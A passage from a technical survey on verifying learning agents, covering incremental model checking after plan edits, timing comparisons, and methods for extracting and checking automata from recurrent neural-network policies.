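For an invariance property, the program keeps the marks from the earlier search and backtracks at any marked state, because that search already inspected everything beyond it. In the lander example, the program starts from the two joint states in the table. One new transition leads from the first to the second, and the other two lead to (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, TRANSMITTING), which is unmarked. The program examines only this one new state, where it finds that rover I can deliver while the lander transmits, which P1 forbids.

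This shortcut doesn't work for response properties, because a new transition can close a cycle through states that the earlier search had found harmless. The program therefore clears all the marks and searches everything downstream of the edit again.

### Local tests for a widened condition

When the learner widens a condition in a single automaton, or in a joint plan that all the agents share, no new state becomes reachable. Gordon therefore replaces the search with a few comparisons. Let y be the condition on the edge from v to w before the edit, and let z be the set of actions the edit adds.

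For an invariance property, the edit passes if the earlier search never reached v, or if z contains no forbidden action.

For a response property □(p → ◇q), the edit passes if it meets two conditions:

- z contains no trigger;
- if every action in y is a response, then every action in z is a response too.

These conditions are enough to preserve the property. Any sequence that the new plan allows becomes a sequence of the old plan if we replace each action from z on this edge with an action from y, choosing one that is not a response if y contains one. The old plan satisfies the property, so every trigger in the resulting sequence has a response. Putting the z actions back adds no triggers. It also removes no responses, because either the substitute was not a response or the z action is one as well.

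The test often rejects harmless edits. Suppose the lander receives in every joint action on some edge, and the learner adds a joint action in which the lander pauses instead. The test rejects the edit even if the lander always receives one step later. It also rejects every edit that adds a trigger, even if the trigger always gets a response. Gordon suggests running the general algorithm whenever the local test rejects an edit, which removes the false errors and keeps the speed for edits that pass.

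### Soundness and completeness

Gordon says that all four algorithms are sound, so an edit that passes is safe. For the restarted searches, she limits this claim to properties about what must happen later, such as response properties, and properties that impose no order, such as invariance properties. Her guarantee for these searches does not cover a requirement that every delivery come after a collection, because that requirement concerns what happened earlier.

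The local invariance test is also complete, but the local response test is not, because its restarted search can give false errors. The search uses the automaton that checks only the first trigger in each sequence, but it cannot determine whether the trigger it has found is the first. Gordon regards these errors as useful, since a later trigger with no response still violates the full property.

She describes the restarted invariance search as complete too. This is true of a single automaton straight after a full check, but the marks can go out of date. If an edit redirects the only edge into a state, the state keeps its mark even though the agent can no longer reach it. If a later edit permits a forbidden action in that state, the program reports a violation that cannot happen. In a group, this can happen on the first edit, because the agents may have been able to reach one of the search's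 starting points only through the transition that has just moved. These errors are false alarms rather than missed violations, and an occasional full search clears them.

Undoing a failed edit carries a more serious risk. The failed search marks the state where it found the forbidden action. If the agent goes back to its old plan but the program keeps the new marks, the program won't check that state when a later edit leads to it, and will accept the edit. An implementation therefore has to restore the old marks along with the old plan.

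### Gordon's timings

Gordon tested the algorithms on three agents with randomly generated plans of 25 or 45 states and 12 joint actions. She used five invariance and five response properties and ran each algorithm six times per property, for a total of 30 runs per property type. All the algorithms received the same plans and the same edits. The program was written in C and ran on a Sun Ultra 10 workstation, so the ratios between running times are now more informative than the times themselves.

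In the first experiment, each edit changed a random entry in one agent's transition table to a random state. The results table gives average times in seconds.

| Task | 25 states, full | 25 states, incremental | 45 states, full | 45 states, incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form the product for invariance | 0.032 | 0.0002 | 0.193 | 0.0006 |
| Check invariance | 0.025 | 0.0002 | 0.212 | 0.0005 |
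| Form the product for response | 0.097 | 0.0006 | 0.587 | 0.0018 |
| Check response | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.091 |

At 45 states, the invariance check became about 400 times faster, while the response check became only twice as fast. The marks probably explain the difference. In a dense random automaton, nearly everything is reachable from any given transition, so a search that has to start without marks saves little.

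No edit in this experiment broke a property, so the times apply only to edits that preserve the properties. Gordon attributed this to the particular plans her program generated. The invariance properties may have been impossible to break. She made them hold at the start by removing the forbidden joint actions from the plans. If she removed these actions from all three plans, as her description suggests, no edit to a single agent could have restored one.

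In the second experiment, the edits widened conditions in a joint plan. With 45 states per agent, a full invariance check took 0.205 seconds, the restarted search 3 microseconds and the local test 2 microseconds. The local test was hardly faster than the restarted search because an edit to a joint plan changes one entry in the product instead of 2,025.

For response properties, the full check took 2,870 seconds on average, or about 48 minutes. The restarted search took 2,424 seconds, and the difference was not statistically significant. The local test took 0.000006 seconds, about 480 million times faster than the full check. Gordon reports this as a half-billion-fold speedup.

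### Where the half-billion comes from

That factor is large mostly because the full check is slow. Checking response properties took 0.183 seconds in the first experiment and 48 minutes in the second. The products were the same size, but the number of violations differed.

Gordon's program listed every accepting state on a reachable cycle rather than stopping at the first violation. It found 12,553 of them per run on average and took 0.23 seconds for each, about the time of one complete search. At 25 states, it found 3,569 per run and took 0.027 seconds for each, again about the time of one complete search.

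The time per violation comes from how the program nests its two searches. Whenever the outer search meets an accepting state, the program wipes the inner search's marks and restarts it. With n states and m transitions, this can take time proportional to n × m, according to the lecture slides *Checking emptiness of Büchi automata*. The standard algorithm takes time proportional to m alone. It never wipes the inner marks, so each search visits a state at most once, as Gaiser and Schwoon (2009) explain in *Comparison of Algorithms for Checking Emptiness on Büchi Automata*.

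Keeping the marks is safe only if the inner searches run in the right order. The standard algorithm starts an inner search from an accepting state when the outer search backtracks from it, having finished with everything beyond. Suppose the inner search from state q has found no cycle, and a later one, from state r, arrives at a state s that q's search had marked. The slides prove that r's search can turn back at s:

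1. If s led to r, then q would lead to r as well, since q leads to s.
2. The outer search finished with q before it finished with r. When q leads to r, this can happen only if q lies on a cycle.
3. The search from q would then have found that cycle, but it found none. So s does not lead to r, and no cycle through r passes through s.

Gordon modified the published algorithm so that the inner search runs before the outer search goes any further. She did this for readability, and for speed when the user wants to stop at the first violation. The change gives up the order that the proof depends on, so her program has to clear the marks each time the inner search runs.

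Gordon's response properties did not need an inner search. Gaiser and Schwoon note that one search is enough for a weak automaton, meaning one in which the states of any cycle are either all accepting or all non-accepting. Her automaton for a violated response property is weak because it waits for a trigger, then for the response, and never returns to an earlier stage. Its product with the agents' plans is also weak.

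A fairer baseline is the full check when it found no violations, which took 0.183 seconds. The local test is about 30,000 times faster than that. It also doesn't need the product with the property automaton, which took another 0.70 seconds to form. Including that time makes the local test about 150,000 times faster. Both figures are rough because the test takes only a few millionths of a second. Its main advantage is that its running time does not grow with the automaton; it took no longer at 45 states than at 25. The test is fast enough that an agent could try many edits until one passes.

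How useful that is depends on how often the test rejects a safe edit. Gordon reports that 33% of the test's predictions were false errors at 25 states and 50% at 45. The test rejected 73% of the edits at both sizes. At 45 states, that was 22 of 30 edits, of which 15 were safe and seven were unsafe, so it let through only eight of the 23 safe edits. The averages for the full check must also come from its runs on the seven unsafe edits, which would have taken more than three hours each, while the other 23 runs probably took well under a second.

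### The worst case

Patching the product always takes less computation than rebuilding it, but the amount still grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five agents of 45 states each, a single edit affects 45⁴, or about 4.1 million, entries, and the program has to keep the whole product in memory between edits.

The restarted search has the same worst case as a full check. The previous search may have covered only a small part of the product, and one new transition can make all the rest reachable, which the program has to inspect for the first time.

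Sokolsky and Smolka, in *Incremental Model Checking in the Modal Mu-Calculus* (1994), proved that the time to update a model checking result cannot, in general, depend only on the size of the change. Their proof builds on earlier work that showed the same limit for finding which points of a graph can be reached from a fixed point. It covers algorithms that keep no global information from one update to the next, including their own.

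A bound on the work of re-checking after one edit can still overstate the work needed for a long series of edits. As long as Gordon's invariance search keeps its marks on visited states, it explores each state only once. An edit that makes a large region reachable takes a lot of work to check, but the search doesn't have to explore that region again after later edits.

Response properties need a more elaborate method to get a similar benefit, because their violations depend on cycles. A violation exists exactly when some accepting state belongs to a reachable strongly connected component (a group of states that can all reach one another) that contains a cycle. Rerunning a linear-time cycle check after every added edge takes time proportional to m² in total, where m is the final number of edges. *An Improved Algorithm for Incremental Cycle Detection and Topological Ordering* (2018) reduced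 the total to about m^(4/3). For a table the size of Gordon's, that is a reduction from roughly 10¹² steps to roughly 10⁸, ignoring smaller factors. *Almost-Linear Time Algorithms for Incremental Graphs* (2023) brought the total close to m and also keeps track of the strongly connected components. Both papers deal with graphs that only gain edges, but a learner that redirects a transition also removes an edge, which can split a component.

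### Sokolsky and Smolka's incremental checker

Sokolsky and Smolka believed their algorithm was the first incremental one for model checking in any logic. They had in mind a designer who keeps revising a specification, not an agent that learns. Their algorithm accepts any number of added and deleted transitions and states at once, whereas Gordon assumes one change at a time and leaves batches to future work. However, their algorithm works on a single automaton, and Gordon points out that it does not help when one agent in a group learns and the product automaton changes as a result.

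The method stores whether each part of the property is true in each state. An edit changes a few of these values directly, and the algorithm then updates the values that depend on them until nothing more changes.

Cycles make re-checking harder because outdated values can support each other. Consider the property "a deadlock is reachable", which is true in a state that has no outgoing transition and in any state with a successor where it is true. Suppose states A and B lead to each other and A also leads to a deadlock, so the property is true in both. If the transition from A to the deadlock is then deleted, neither state can reach a deadlock any more. But continuing from the old values would leave the property true in both, because each state still has the other as a successor where it is marked true.

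To handle this, the algorithm first sets the doubtful values to false, then restores those that have independent support. For properties that hold unless something refutes them, it does the reverse, first setting the doubtful values to true.

Sokolsky and Smolka tested their incremental algorithm on Milner's scheduler, a common benchmark consisting of a ring of identical processes. With ten processes, the first check for deadlocks took 18.90 seconds, against 18.65 for the ordinary algorithm, so the extra bookkeeping added only 0.25 seconds. They then deleted the transition that starts the ring, which leaves the scheduler stuck in its first state. The re-check took 0.01 seconds for every ring size from two processes to ten.

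They chose that example to show the best case, and they also give a bad one, in which the designer adds one more state to a long chain of states that ends in a deadlock. The algorithm provisionally changes a value at the end of the chain, passes the change back to the start, finds that it was wrong and reverses it along the whole chain. This took about 75% longer than the original check, so checking the new chain from scratch would have been faster.

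### Reusing a proof instead of a search

Later methods often keep a proof from the previous check instead of a record of visited states. For invariance properties the usual proof is an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that

- contains every initial state;
- has no transition leading out of it;
- contains no state where a forbidden action is possible.

If no transition leads out of a set of states and no transition within it permits a forbidden action, an agent that starts in the set never takes a forbidden action. After an edit, only the changed transitions need to be checked. If each changed transition that starts in the set also ends in it and permits no forbidden action, the old set proves the same property for the new automaton. If one of them leads out of the set, the proof fails, but the property may still hold.

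The states that Gordon's full search marks form the smallest inductive invariant. A larger invariant allows more edits without further search. If an edit leads to a harmless state that the agent could not reach before, Gordon's program has to search onwards from that state, while a larger invariant may already include it.

IC3, also known as property directed reachability, builds inductive invariants without listing states one by one. It describes sets of states with logical formulas and uses a solver to reason about them. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) outlines the algorithm, which keeps a series of growing sets, called frames, that overestimate what the system can reach. It checks whether a bad state can be reached in one step from the latest frame. If so, it traces the path backwards and either finds a real violation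 or adds a formula that excludes the states on the path. When two successive frames are equal, that frame is an inductive invariant.

Standard IC3 starts from scratch on every run. *Incremental Property Directed Reachability* (2023) extends it so that a run can reuse results from an earlier run on a related system. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026), which checks whether two circuits behave identically, starts IC3 from a set that is only suspected to be an invariant. The run ends after one round if the guess is right; otherwise, IC3 drops the wrong part and continues, remaining sound and complete. After an edit, an agent could use its old invariant as the same kind of guess, since it is probably almost right.

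Researchers have also applied this idea to neural networks. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes that most verifiers treat every task as new, even when many are similar. Its method starts the solver from earlier solutions or from information gathered in an earlier search.

### Stored graphs and stored proofs for programs

For ordinary software, some tools store the graph of program states from one version and re-explore only the parts that differ in the next. Bianculli, Filieri and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties*, work from the program's text instead. Their tool, which checks programs in a subset of C, attaches the verification results to the program's syntax tree. After a change, it processes only the part of the tree that encloses the change.

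The tool outperformed full re-verification when the programmer had annotated every function and loop with what it should do. Without annotations, the gains ranged from significant to striking, depending on the program's structure and the location of the change. Location matters in this case because the tool has to work through the program in order, much as Gordon's search has to cover everything downstream of an edit.

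*Learning to Formulate* (2026) applies stored proofs to the design of AI hardware and software, where an automated process revises the design at every step. It keeps definitions, assumptions and proofs in a graph that records their dependencies. After a change, it rechecks the altered items and everything that depends on them, and keeps the rest. The graph has no cycles, so no proof can support itself, a problem that Sokolsky and Smolka had to work around.

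Nearly all of these methods need to know what changed. Gordon's learner can supply this because it made the edit itself. *Runtime Semantic Discovery for Evolving Action Alphabets* (2026) considers a system whose observer sees only a stream of actions, with no list of changes and no boundary between the old part and the new. An agent that learns by adjusting the weights of a neural network poses a similar problem. One training step may alter every weight slightly, and the new weights don't show which transitions have changed.

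## Extracting an automaton from a neural-network policy

A neural network's behaviour is encoded in its weights, with no table of transitions for a model checker to read. Checking the network therefore requires first building an automaton that describes its behaviour.

A policy without memory chooses each action from the current observation alone, so the checker needs no states beyond those of the environment model. A recurrent neural network is harder to check. It reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. Like an automaton's state, the hidden state holds whatever the network retains of the past, but it can take too many values to list. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes such a network as a deterministic machine with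 possibly infinitely many states.

### What the automaton has to include

Let N be the network and A the automaton that someone has extracted from it. A successful check shows that ℒ(A) ⊆ ℒ(P). The result carries over to the network only if the automaton includes everything the network can do:

ℒ(N) ⊆ ℒ(A) ⊆ ℒ(P)

If the automaton allows behaviour that the network does not, the model checker may report violations that never occur in the network. Running the reported sequence on the network exposes these false alarms. An automaton that omits some of the network's behaviour is more dangerous, because the model checker can report that a property holds when the omitted behaviour violates it. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that verification needs only an automaton that allows at least everything the network does,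 not an exact copy.

Most extraction methods use automata that accept or reject finite sequences, called words. Such automata are enough for checking invariance properties, because any violation shows up after finitely many steps.

### Angluin's algorithm

Much of this work builds on L\*, an algorithm for learning an unknown automaton that *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced. L\* sends two kinds of query to a "teacher". A membership query checks whether the unknown automaton accepts a given word. An equivalence query presents a complete hypothesis, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a word that the hypothesis gets wrong.

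Suppose a rover can collect a sample (c) or deliver all the samples it holds (d). It can hold at most two, so a word is possible unless it contains ccc. L\* is given the two actions but not this rule.

1. The algorithm asks about the empty word, c and d. All three are possible, so nothing yet distinguishes one state from another. The first hypothesis has a single state and allows every word.
2. An equivalence query returns the counterexample ccc. Further membership queries locate the error: the continuation cc is possible from the start but not after c. The start and c must therefore lead to different states, and L\* adds cc to its list of tests.
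3. The new hypothesis has two states but still allows every word, because the test cc gives the same answer after c as after cc. The teacher returns ccc again. This time the algorithm finds that one more c is possible after c but not after cc, so it adds a state for cc and the test c.
4. While filling in the table, L\* finds that ccc behaves like none of the existing states, and adds a fourth. Every further action now leads to a row that is already there. The teacher confirms the hypothesis and the process ends.

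| Word leading to the state | Possible as it stands? | Possible with c added? | Possible with cc added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty word | yes | yes | yes |
| c | yes | yes | no |
| cc | yes | no | no |
| ccc | no | no | no |

The table also gives the transitions. For example, the word cd has the same answers as the empty word, so delivering after one collection returns to the initial state. The last row stands for words the rover cannot perform. Removing it leaves three states, for an empty, half-full and full hold. These states form an agent automaton that a model checker can take as input.

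The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* prove that L\* is efficient. If the smallest correct automaton has m states, L\* needs at most m equivalence queries, because each counterexample adds at least one state and the hypothesis never has more than m. Filling the table takes at most m²(1 + k) membership queries (48 for the rover), where k is the number of actions. Locating the errors in counterexamples of length n takes roughly another m log n membership queries.

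When the teacher is a neural network, a membership query is easily answered by running the network on the word and reading its output. The equivalence query is the obstacle, because answering it would require comparing the network with the hypothesis on infinitely many words.

### A recurrent network as the teacher

Weiss and colleagues answer equivalence queries approximately by building a second automaton from the network's hidden states. They divide the space of hidden states into finitely many cells and treat each cell as one state of the automaton. To find where a cell's transitions lead, their program starts the network from the first hidden state it encountered in that cell, feeds it each possible input, and records which cell the resulting hidden state falls in. This second automaton can be wrong because other hidden states in the same cell may lead to different cells.

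The program then steps through the L\* hypothesis and the cell automaton in parallel. If it finds a word that the network and the hypothesis classify differently, it returns that word to L\* as a counterexample.

The program may also find two words that end in the same cell but in different states of the hypothesis. The hypothesis has no redundant states, so there must be some continuation that it accepts after one word and rejects after the other. The program runs both extended words through the network. If the network disagrees with the hypothesis on either word, L\* gets that word as a counterexample. If they agree on both, the cell has combined hidden states that behave differently, so the program splits it. Extraction ends when the two automata agree or time runs out.

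The partition starts as a single cell, and most splits add one more. The first split is larger, producing up to 2¹⁰ cells in the experiments, to keep the process from settling too early on a tiny automaton.

From networks that had learned the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over 0 and 1, the method recovered every target automaton in under two seconds. The rover's rule is the fourth of these grammars, with c in place of 0. Nine further networks, with hidden-state sizes of 50, 100 and 500, had learned random ten-state automata. Eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and average agreement with the networks was at least 99.8%, even on words 1,000 symbols long. An older method divides every dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals, which gives 2⁵⁰ cells for the smallest of these networks. It often produced more than 60,000 states and had not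 finished after 1,000 seconds.

Extraction also exposed faults that ordinary testing had missed. One network recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the extraction program found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds.

Every counterexample from this method is real, because the program confirms it on the network. But Weiss and colleagues state that agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network. In one of their 54 experiments on random languages, the process accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. A model checker would not have detected the mismatch, because it examines only the automaton.

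Any method that partitions hidden states assumes that states with the same meaning lie close together. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 1,350 networks trained on languages with known automata. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, separated the hidden states perfectly in 91% of cases when trained on the correct automaton states. K-means, a common clustering method that does not use those labels, did so in 58%, even with eight times as many clusters as the automaton had states. Another clustering method, mean shift, scored almost perfectly at one setting, but it produced up to 1,500 clusters from about 2,500 points, so it hardly grouped them. The paper concludes that safety-critical applications cannot rely on clustering alone.

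### Discretising a policy's memory

The networks discussed so far only accept or reject words, whereas a policy has to choose among actions, and its observations may be images. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, handled both differences by changing the network so that its memory takes only discrete values.

They use a quantised bottleneck, a small network that compresses a vector into a short code and then reconstructs the vector from it. Each unit of the code is −1, 0 or +1. The procedure has four steps.

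1. Train the recurrent policy as usual and record the hidden states and observation features that occur while it runs.
2. Train one bottleneck to reconstruct the hidden states and another to reconstruct the observation features.
3. Insert both into the policy, so that everything it remembers or observes passes through a discrete code. If performance drops, train the combined network further to match the original policy's action probabilities.
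4. Run the new network, list the codes that occur and tabulate the transitions between them. Then merge equivalent states and observations.

The result is a Moore machine, an automaton in which each state determines an action. Rounding to three values normally prevents training, because small changes to the input leave the output unchanged. Koul and colleagues avoided this problem by ignoring the rounding when computing how to adjust the weights.

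They first tested the method on problems with known answers. It recovered the minimal machine for six of the seven Tomita grammars, although the fifth needed the larger of two bottlenecks. It also succeeded in 11 of 12 runs on artificial tasks that required memory, observation or both. They then applied it to six Atari games, using four combinations of bottleneck sizes for each.

| Game | Score of the original network | Score of the machine | States | Distinct observations |
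|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

Some of these machines are small enough to read. The three-state Pong machine uses no memory, since each observation leads to the same action whatever came before. The Freeway machine always moves up. The Bowling machine performs a fixed opening and then repeats a loop, without using the screen. Ignoring the screen can work because the experiments used deterministic versions of the games.

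An extracted machine can lack behaviour that the original network has. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The original network does this, but the extracted machine does not, so it waits until the game times out. Koul and colleagues traced the failure to poor reconstruction of rare situations. This matters for verification because a well-trained policy's remaining faults are also likely to occur in rare situations. The transition table also contains only transitions from the recorded runs, so it may omit some of the policy's behaviour.

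### Checking the controller in its environment

*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) added the model checking that Koul and colleagues had left to future work. It deals with partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which are Markov decision processes where the agent sees only an observation that several states may share.

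They use a quantised bottleneck to extract a finite-state controller, which has a finite set of memory nodes and two rules. The first rule gives the probability of each action for the current node and observation. The second determines the next node from the current node, observation and action. Combining the controller with the POMDP produces a Markov chain in which each state pairs a memory node with an environment state. The model checker PRISM then computes the exact probability or expected cost by solving linear equations like those for the stuck rover.

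A small example from the paper shows why the controller needs memory. An agent must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9, but three of the states look identical to it. If the controller has one memory node and always goes up, it reaches the goal with probability 1/3. A controller with two nodes can meet the requirement by alternating between up and down.

When a check fails, there are two possible remedies: giving the controller more memory or training the network further. To choose between them, Carr and colleagues collect the critical pairs of memory node and state behind the violation and measure how random the controller's choices are there. Their measure is entropy, scaled to run from 0 for a certain choice to 1 for a uniformly random one:

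H(μ) = −Σ μ(a) log μ(a)

Here μ(a) is the probability of action a, and the base of the logarithm is the number of actions. High average entropy suggests that the network never learned what to do in these situations, so they retrain it. To get new examples, they start from the critical states and run a policy that can see the full state and satisfies the requirement. Low entropy suggests that the network has a definite policy but the controller has too few nodes to express it, so they enlarge the bottleneck. The controller that always goes up has entropy 0, so they correctly give it more memory.

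The experiments covered mazes and grids, where the aim was to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost, and a navigation task with moving obstacles. The largest navigation problem had 160,000 states. Its extracted controller had nine memory nodes and reached the target safely with probability 0.98. The computation took more than two hours. PRISM-POMDP, a solver that computes near-optimal policies, ran out of memory on all but the smallest navigation problem.

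The solvers were much faster on small problems, taking under a second on the smallest maze, while extraction took 80 seconds. Carr and colleagues report that their controllers came within 2% of the optimum, which is roughly true for the four smallest mazes and grids. On the next size up, the controllers' cost was about 10% above the best solver's result for the maze and 9% for the grid. Their earlier method, which used a hand-designed memory structure, did far worse on large problems. Its expected cost on the 625-state grid was 531, compared with 35 for the extracted controller.

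PRISM's proof covers the controller in the modelled environment, not the recurrent network. An engineer can avoid this problem by deploying the controller instead of the network. The proof then applies to the policy that runs, as long as the POMDP describes the environment correctly.

### Black-box checking

If the network itself has to run, the checker needs a way to test its conclusions on the network. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) studied this problem for systems whose internal structure is hidden, combining automata learning, model checking and testing in a loop.

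1. Learn a hypothesis automaton from experiments on the system.
2. Check the property on the hypothesis.
3. If the model checker finds a counterexample, replay it on the system. If the system behaves as predicted, the fault is real. Otherwise, the mismatch refines the hypothesis.
4. If the hypothesis satisfies the property, test whether it matches the system. Any difference refines the hypothesis, and the loop starts again.

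The system must be deterministic, and the tester must be able to reset it and must know the possible inputs and an upper limit n on the number of states. The limit makes it possible to confirm a violation of a response property, even though the violation is an infinite sequence that no one can replay in full. If the system completes the cycle of a lasso (a finite prefix followed by a repeating cycle) n times in a row, it must have been in the same state at two of the n + 1 points where a repetition starts or ends, so it can repeat the cycle forever.

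Even with these assumptions, Peled and colleagues prove that the worst case is exponential in the number of states. Suppose a system allows the same p inputs in every state. If a tester has made fewer than pⁿ⁻¹ moves, some sequence of n − 1 inputs remains untried. A different system with n states could behave identically so far but deadlock after that sequence, like a combination lock. The tester cannot rule this out without trying every combination, and with 12 inputs and 10 states there are about five billion. A recurrent network has no obvious limit on its number of states, so even a guarantee that takes this much testing is usually unavailable for a network.

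The loop can still find faults early, because it checks every hypothesis, including the first crude ones. Vaandrager and van den Bos carried out the first systematic evaluation of black-box checking, on 77 benchmark models. They observe, however, that most applications run the model checker only on the last hypothesis, when testing finds no more differences. Black-box checking starts with no model. Peled and Yannakakis later worked with Alex Groce on starting from an outdated model, which suits a retrained agent.

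### Property-directed verification

Khmelnitsky and colleagues applied the same loop to recurrent networks. Their method uses L\* to build hypotheses and replays every counterexample on the network. When a hypothesis satisfies the property, the method searches a random sample of words for one that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. If it finds none, it reports that the property holds.

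A short calculation shows how many words it needs. Suppose the hypothesis misses words with a total probability of at least ε. Each random word then reveals an omission with probability at least ε, so k words all fail to do so with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is no more than e^(−εk). To keep the total risk over all rounds below γ, the method allows half as much risk in each new round. After r earlier rounds, the number of words is

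k = (1/ε) (ln(1/γ) + (r + 1) ln 2)

The experiments used ε = γ = 0.0005, so the first round takes about 16,600 words.

For the main comparison, Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained 30 networks on random automata with up to 30 states and wrote 138 specifications. The original automata satisfied all of them, so any violation by a network was an error in what it had learned. They compared their method with plain random sampling and with extracting a complete automaton before checking it.

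| Method | Average time | Specifications with a confirmed fault | Average length of counterexample | Average queries to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract first, then check | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed verification | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

Random sampling found the most faults, but its counterexamples were ten times as long and therefore harder to learn from. When the automaton was extracted before checking, most of the work went into detail that was irrelevant to the property. The final automata had 319 states on average, compared with 26 for the property-directed method.

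A short counterexample may also reveal a pattern. One network wrongly accepted a, b, c, e, e, and in the extracted automaton the first four letters formed a loop. The network made the same mistake for every number of repetitions of the loop from 1 to 100. The researchers found such patterns in 81 of the 109 faults. A hundred repetitions are good evidence of a systematic error, but without a limit on the number of states, they do not prove that the error persists however many times the loop is repeated.

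A reported fault is certain, because the network has produced it. A pass means only that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the network violates the property on less than a fraction ε of words, weighted by the distribution that generated the tests. The random words in these experiments used five letters with equal probability. If a network fails only after one particular opening of ten letters, a random word begins that way with probability below 1 in 9.7 million, and 16,600 words have less than a 0.2% chance of including one. The tests would therefore probably miss the fault, even if a rover's daily routine began with those ten letters and triggered it every day.

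### Estimating violations instead of enumerating states

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) argues that extraction of the kind Carr and colleagues use is restricted to small networks because its discretisation scales exponentially with the dimension of the hidden state.

A bottleneck of 64 three-valued units has 3⁶⁴, or about 3.4 × 10³⁰, possible codes, but the Pong policy used fewer than 400 of them, and the largest number used for any of the Atari games was 2,621. Listing the codes that occur therefore takes little computation. A proof about the network must also show that the remaining codes are unreachable or harmless, and the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of units.

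Marzari and Marchesini estimate how common violations are instead of trying to cover every case. For a given situation, such as a robot standing next to an obstacle, they consider the hidden states the policy could have and ask what fraction of them lead to a bad action. They prove that computing this fraction exactly is #P-hard, so no efficient solution is known. Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates it in three steps.

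1. During training, record which hidden states occur in which situations, and train a classifier to recognise feasible combinations.
2. For the situation of interest, draw random hidden states and keep those that the classifier judges feasible.
3. Run the policy from each of these and count the bad actions.

The error bound is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty in that measurement and the sampling error. Suppose the measured error rate is 1% and the user wants a total error of at most 5 percentage points with 99.9% confidence. If the other two terms are limited to 2 points each, the method needs about 10,400 examples to test the classifier and as many feasible hidden states to test the policy.

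In the main experiments, robots had to avoid obstacles on a grid. The exact method in the table computes bounds on the network's outputs and uses the same classifier.

| Grid | Hidden units | Violations, exact method | Violations, sampling without the classifier | Violations, RNN-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43% in 216 s | 23.87% | 1.42% in 0.03 s |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 21.24% | 13.37% in 0.02 s |
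| 16 × 16 | 12 | no result in 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% in 0.02 s |

Without the classifier, most of the sampled hidden states are ones the policy would never reach, which inflates the violation rate. RNN-ProVe also handled a task where two robots push a box together, with violation rates below 2%. However, its largest network had 32 hidden units, the same number as the Atari policies of Koul and colleagues and far fewer than the 500 that Weiss and colleagues handled. The experiments show it is much faster than the exact method, but not that it can handle larger networks than extraction can.

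On the 16 × 16 grid, the measured violation rate was 0.79% with a stated margin of error of 2.61 percentage points, so the true rate could be zero or above 3%. The method also weights every feasible hidden state equally, regardless of how often the robot is in it, so a rate of 13% does not mean that 13% of missions end in a collision. The classifier learns from hidden states that occurred in training, and its measured error rate may not hold if the deployed robot meets different conditions. Finally, the method examines one decision at a time, which is not enough to establish a response property such as P2.

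### Which policies the tools can check

The most mature tools also check single decisions, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026). The user specifies a set of inputs, such as all sensor readings close to those of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, and the tool determines whether the network would choose "forward" for any of them. For networks without memory, tools such as Marabou are sound and complete, but their running time can grow exponentially with the network's size. Faster tools compute outer bounds on the network's outputs, so they are still sound but may leave a question undecided.

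Properties that span many steps remain much harder to verify, because the checker has to follow the policy and the environment together. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for this kind of verification and named scale as the main bottleneck. They also listed recurrent policies and teams of learning agents as open problems.

Many verification tools rely on a network being piecewise linear, but transformers, the networks behind current language models, are not, because of their attention mechanism. A transformer also reads its history directly instead of compressing it into one recurrent hidden state, so it is not obvious how to apply the partitions and bottlenecks described here. L\* and black-box checking need only inputs and outputs, so they could in principle still work where the actions form a small fixed set and the agent responds deterministically. Language-model agents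 often meet neither condition. One alternative is to learn a Markov chain from recordings of their behaviour.

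## Updating a learned automaton when the agent changes

Extracting an automaton can take millions of queries, and further training may leave much of the agent's behaviour unchanged. The old automaton is then wrong in places, but it still shows which queries are worth making.

### Checking an outdated model

*Adaptive Model Checking* (Groce, Peled and Yannakakis, 2006) extends black-box checking to cases where an outdated model already exists. The loop is the same, but it starts by checking the old model, and L\* starts with information from that model instead of an empty table. A counterexample is still a real fault only if the system reproduces it; otherwise it helps to correct the model. When a new model satisfies the property, the engineers may skip the time-consuming search for further mismatches between the model and the system if they think the model is accurate enough.

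The learner reuses two lists of words from the old model: access sequences, which each lead to one state, and separating sequences, which are continuations that distinguish states. It discards the old answers and fills every entry in the new table by querying the current system.

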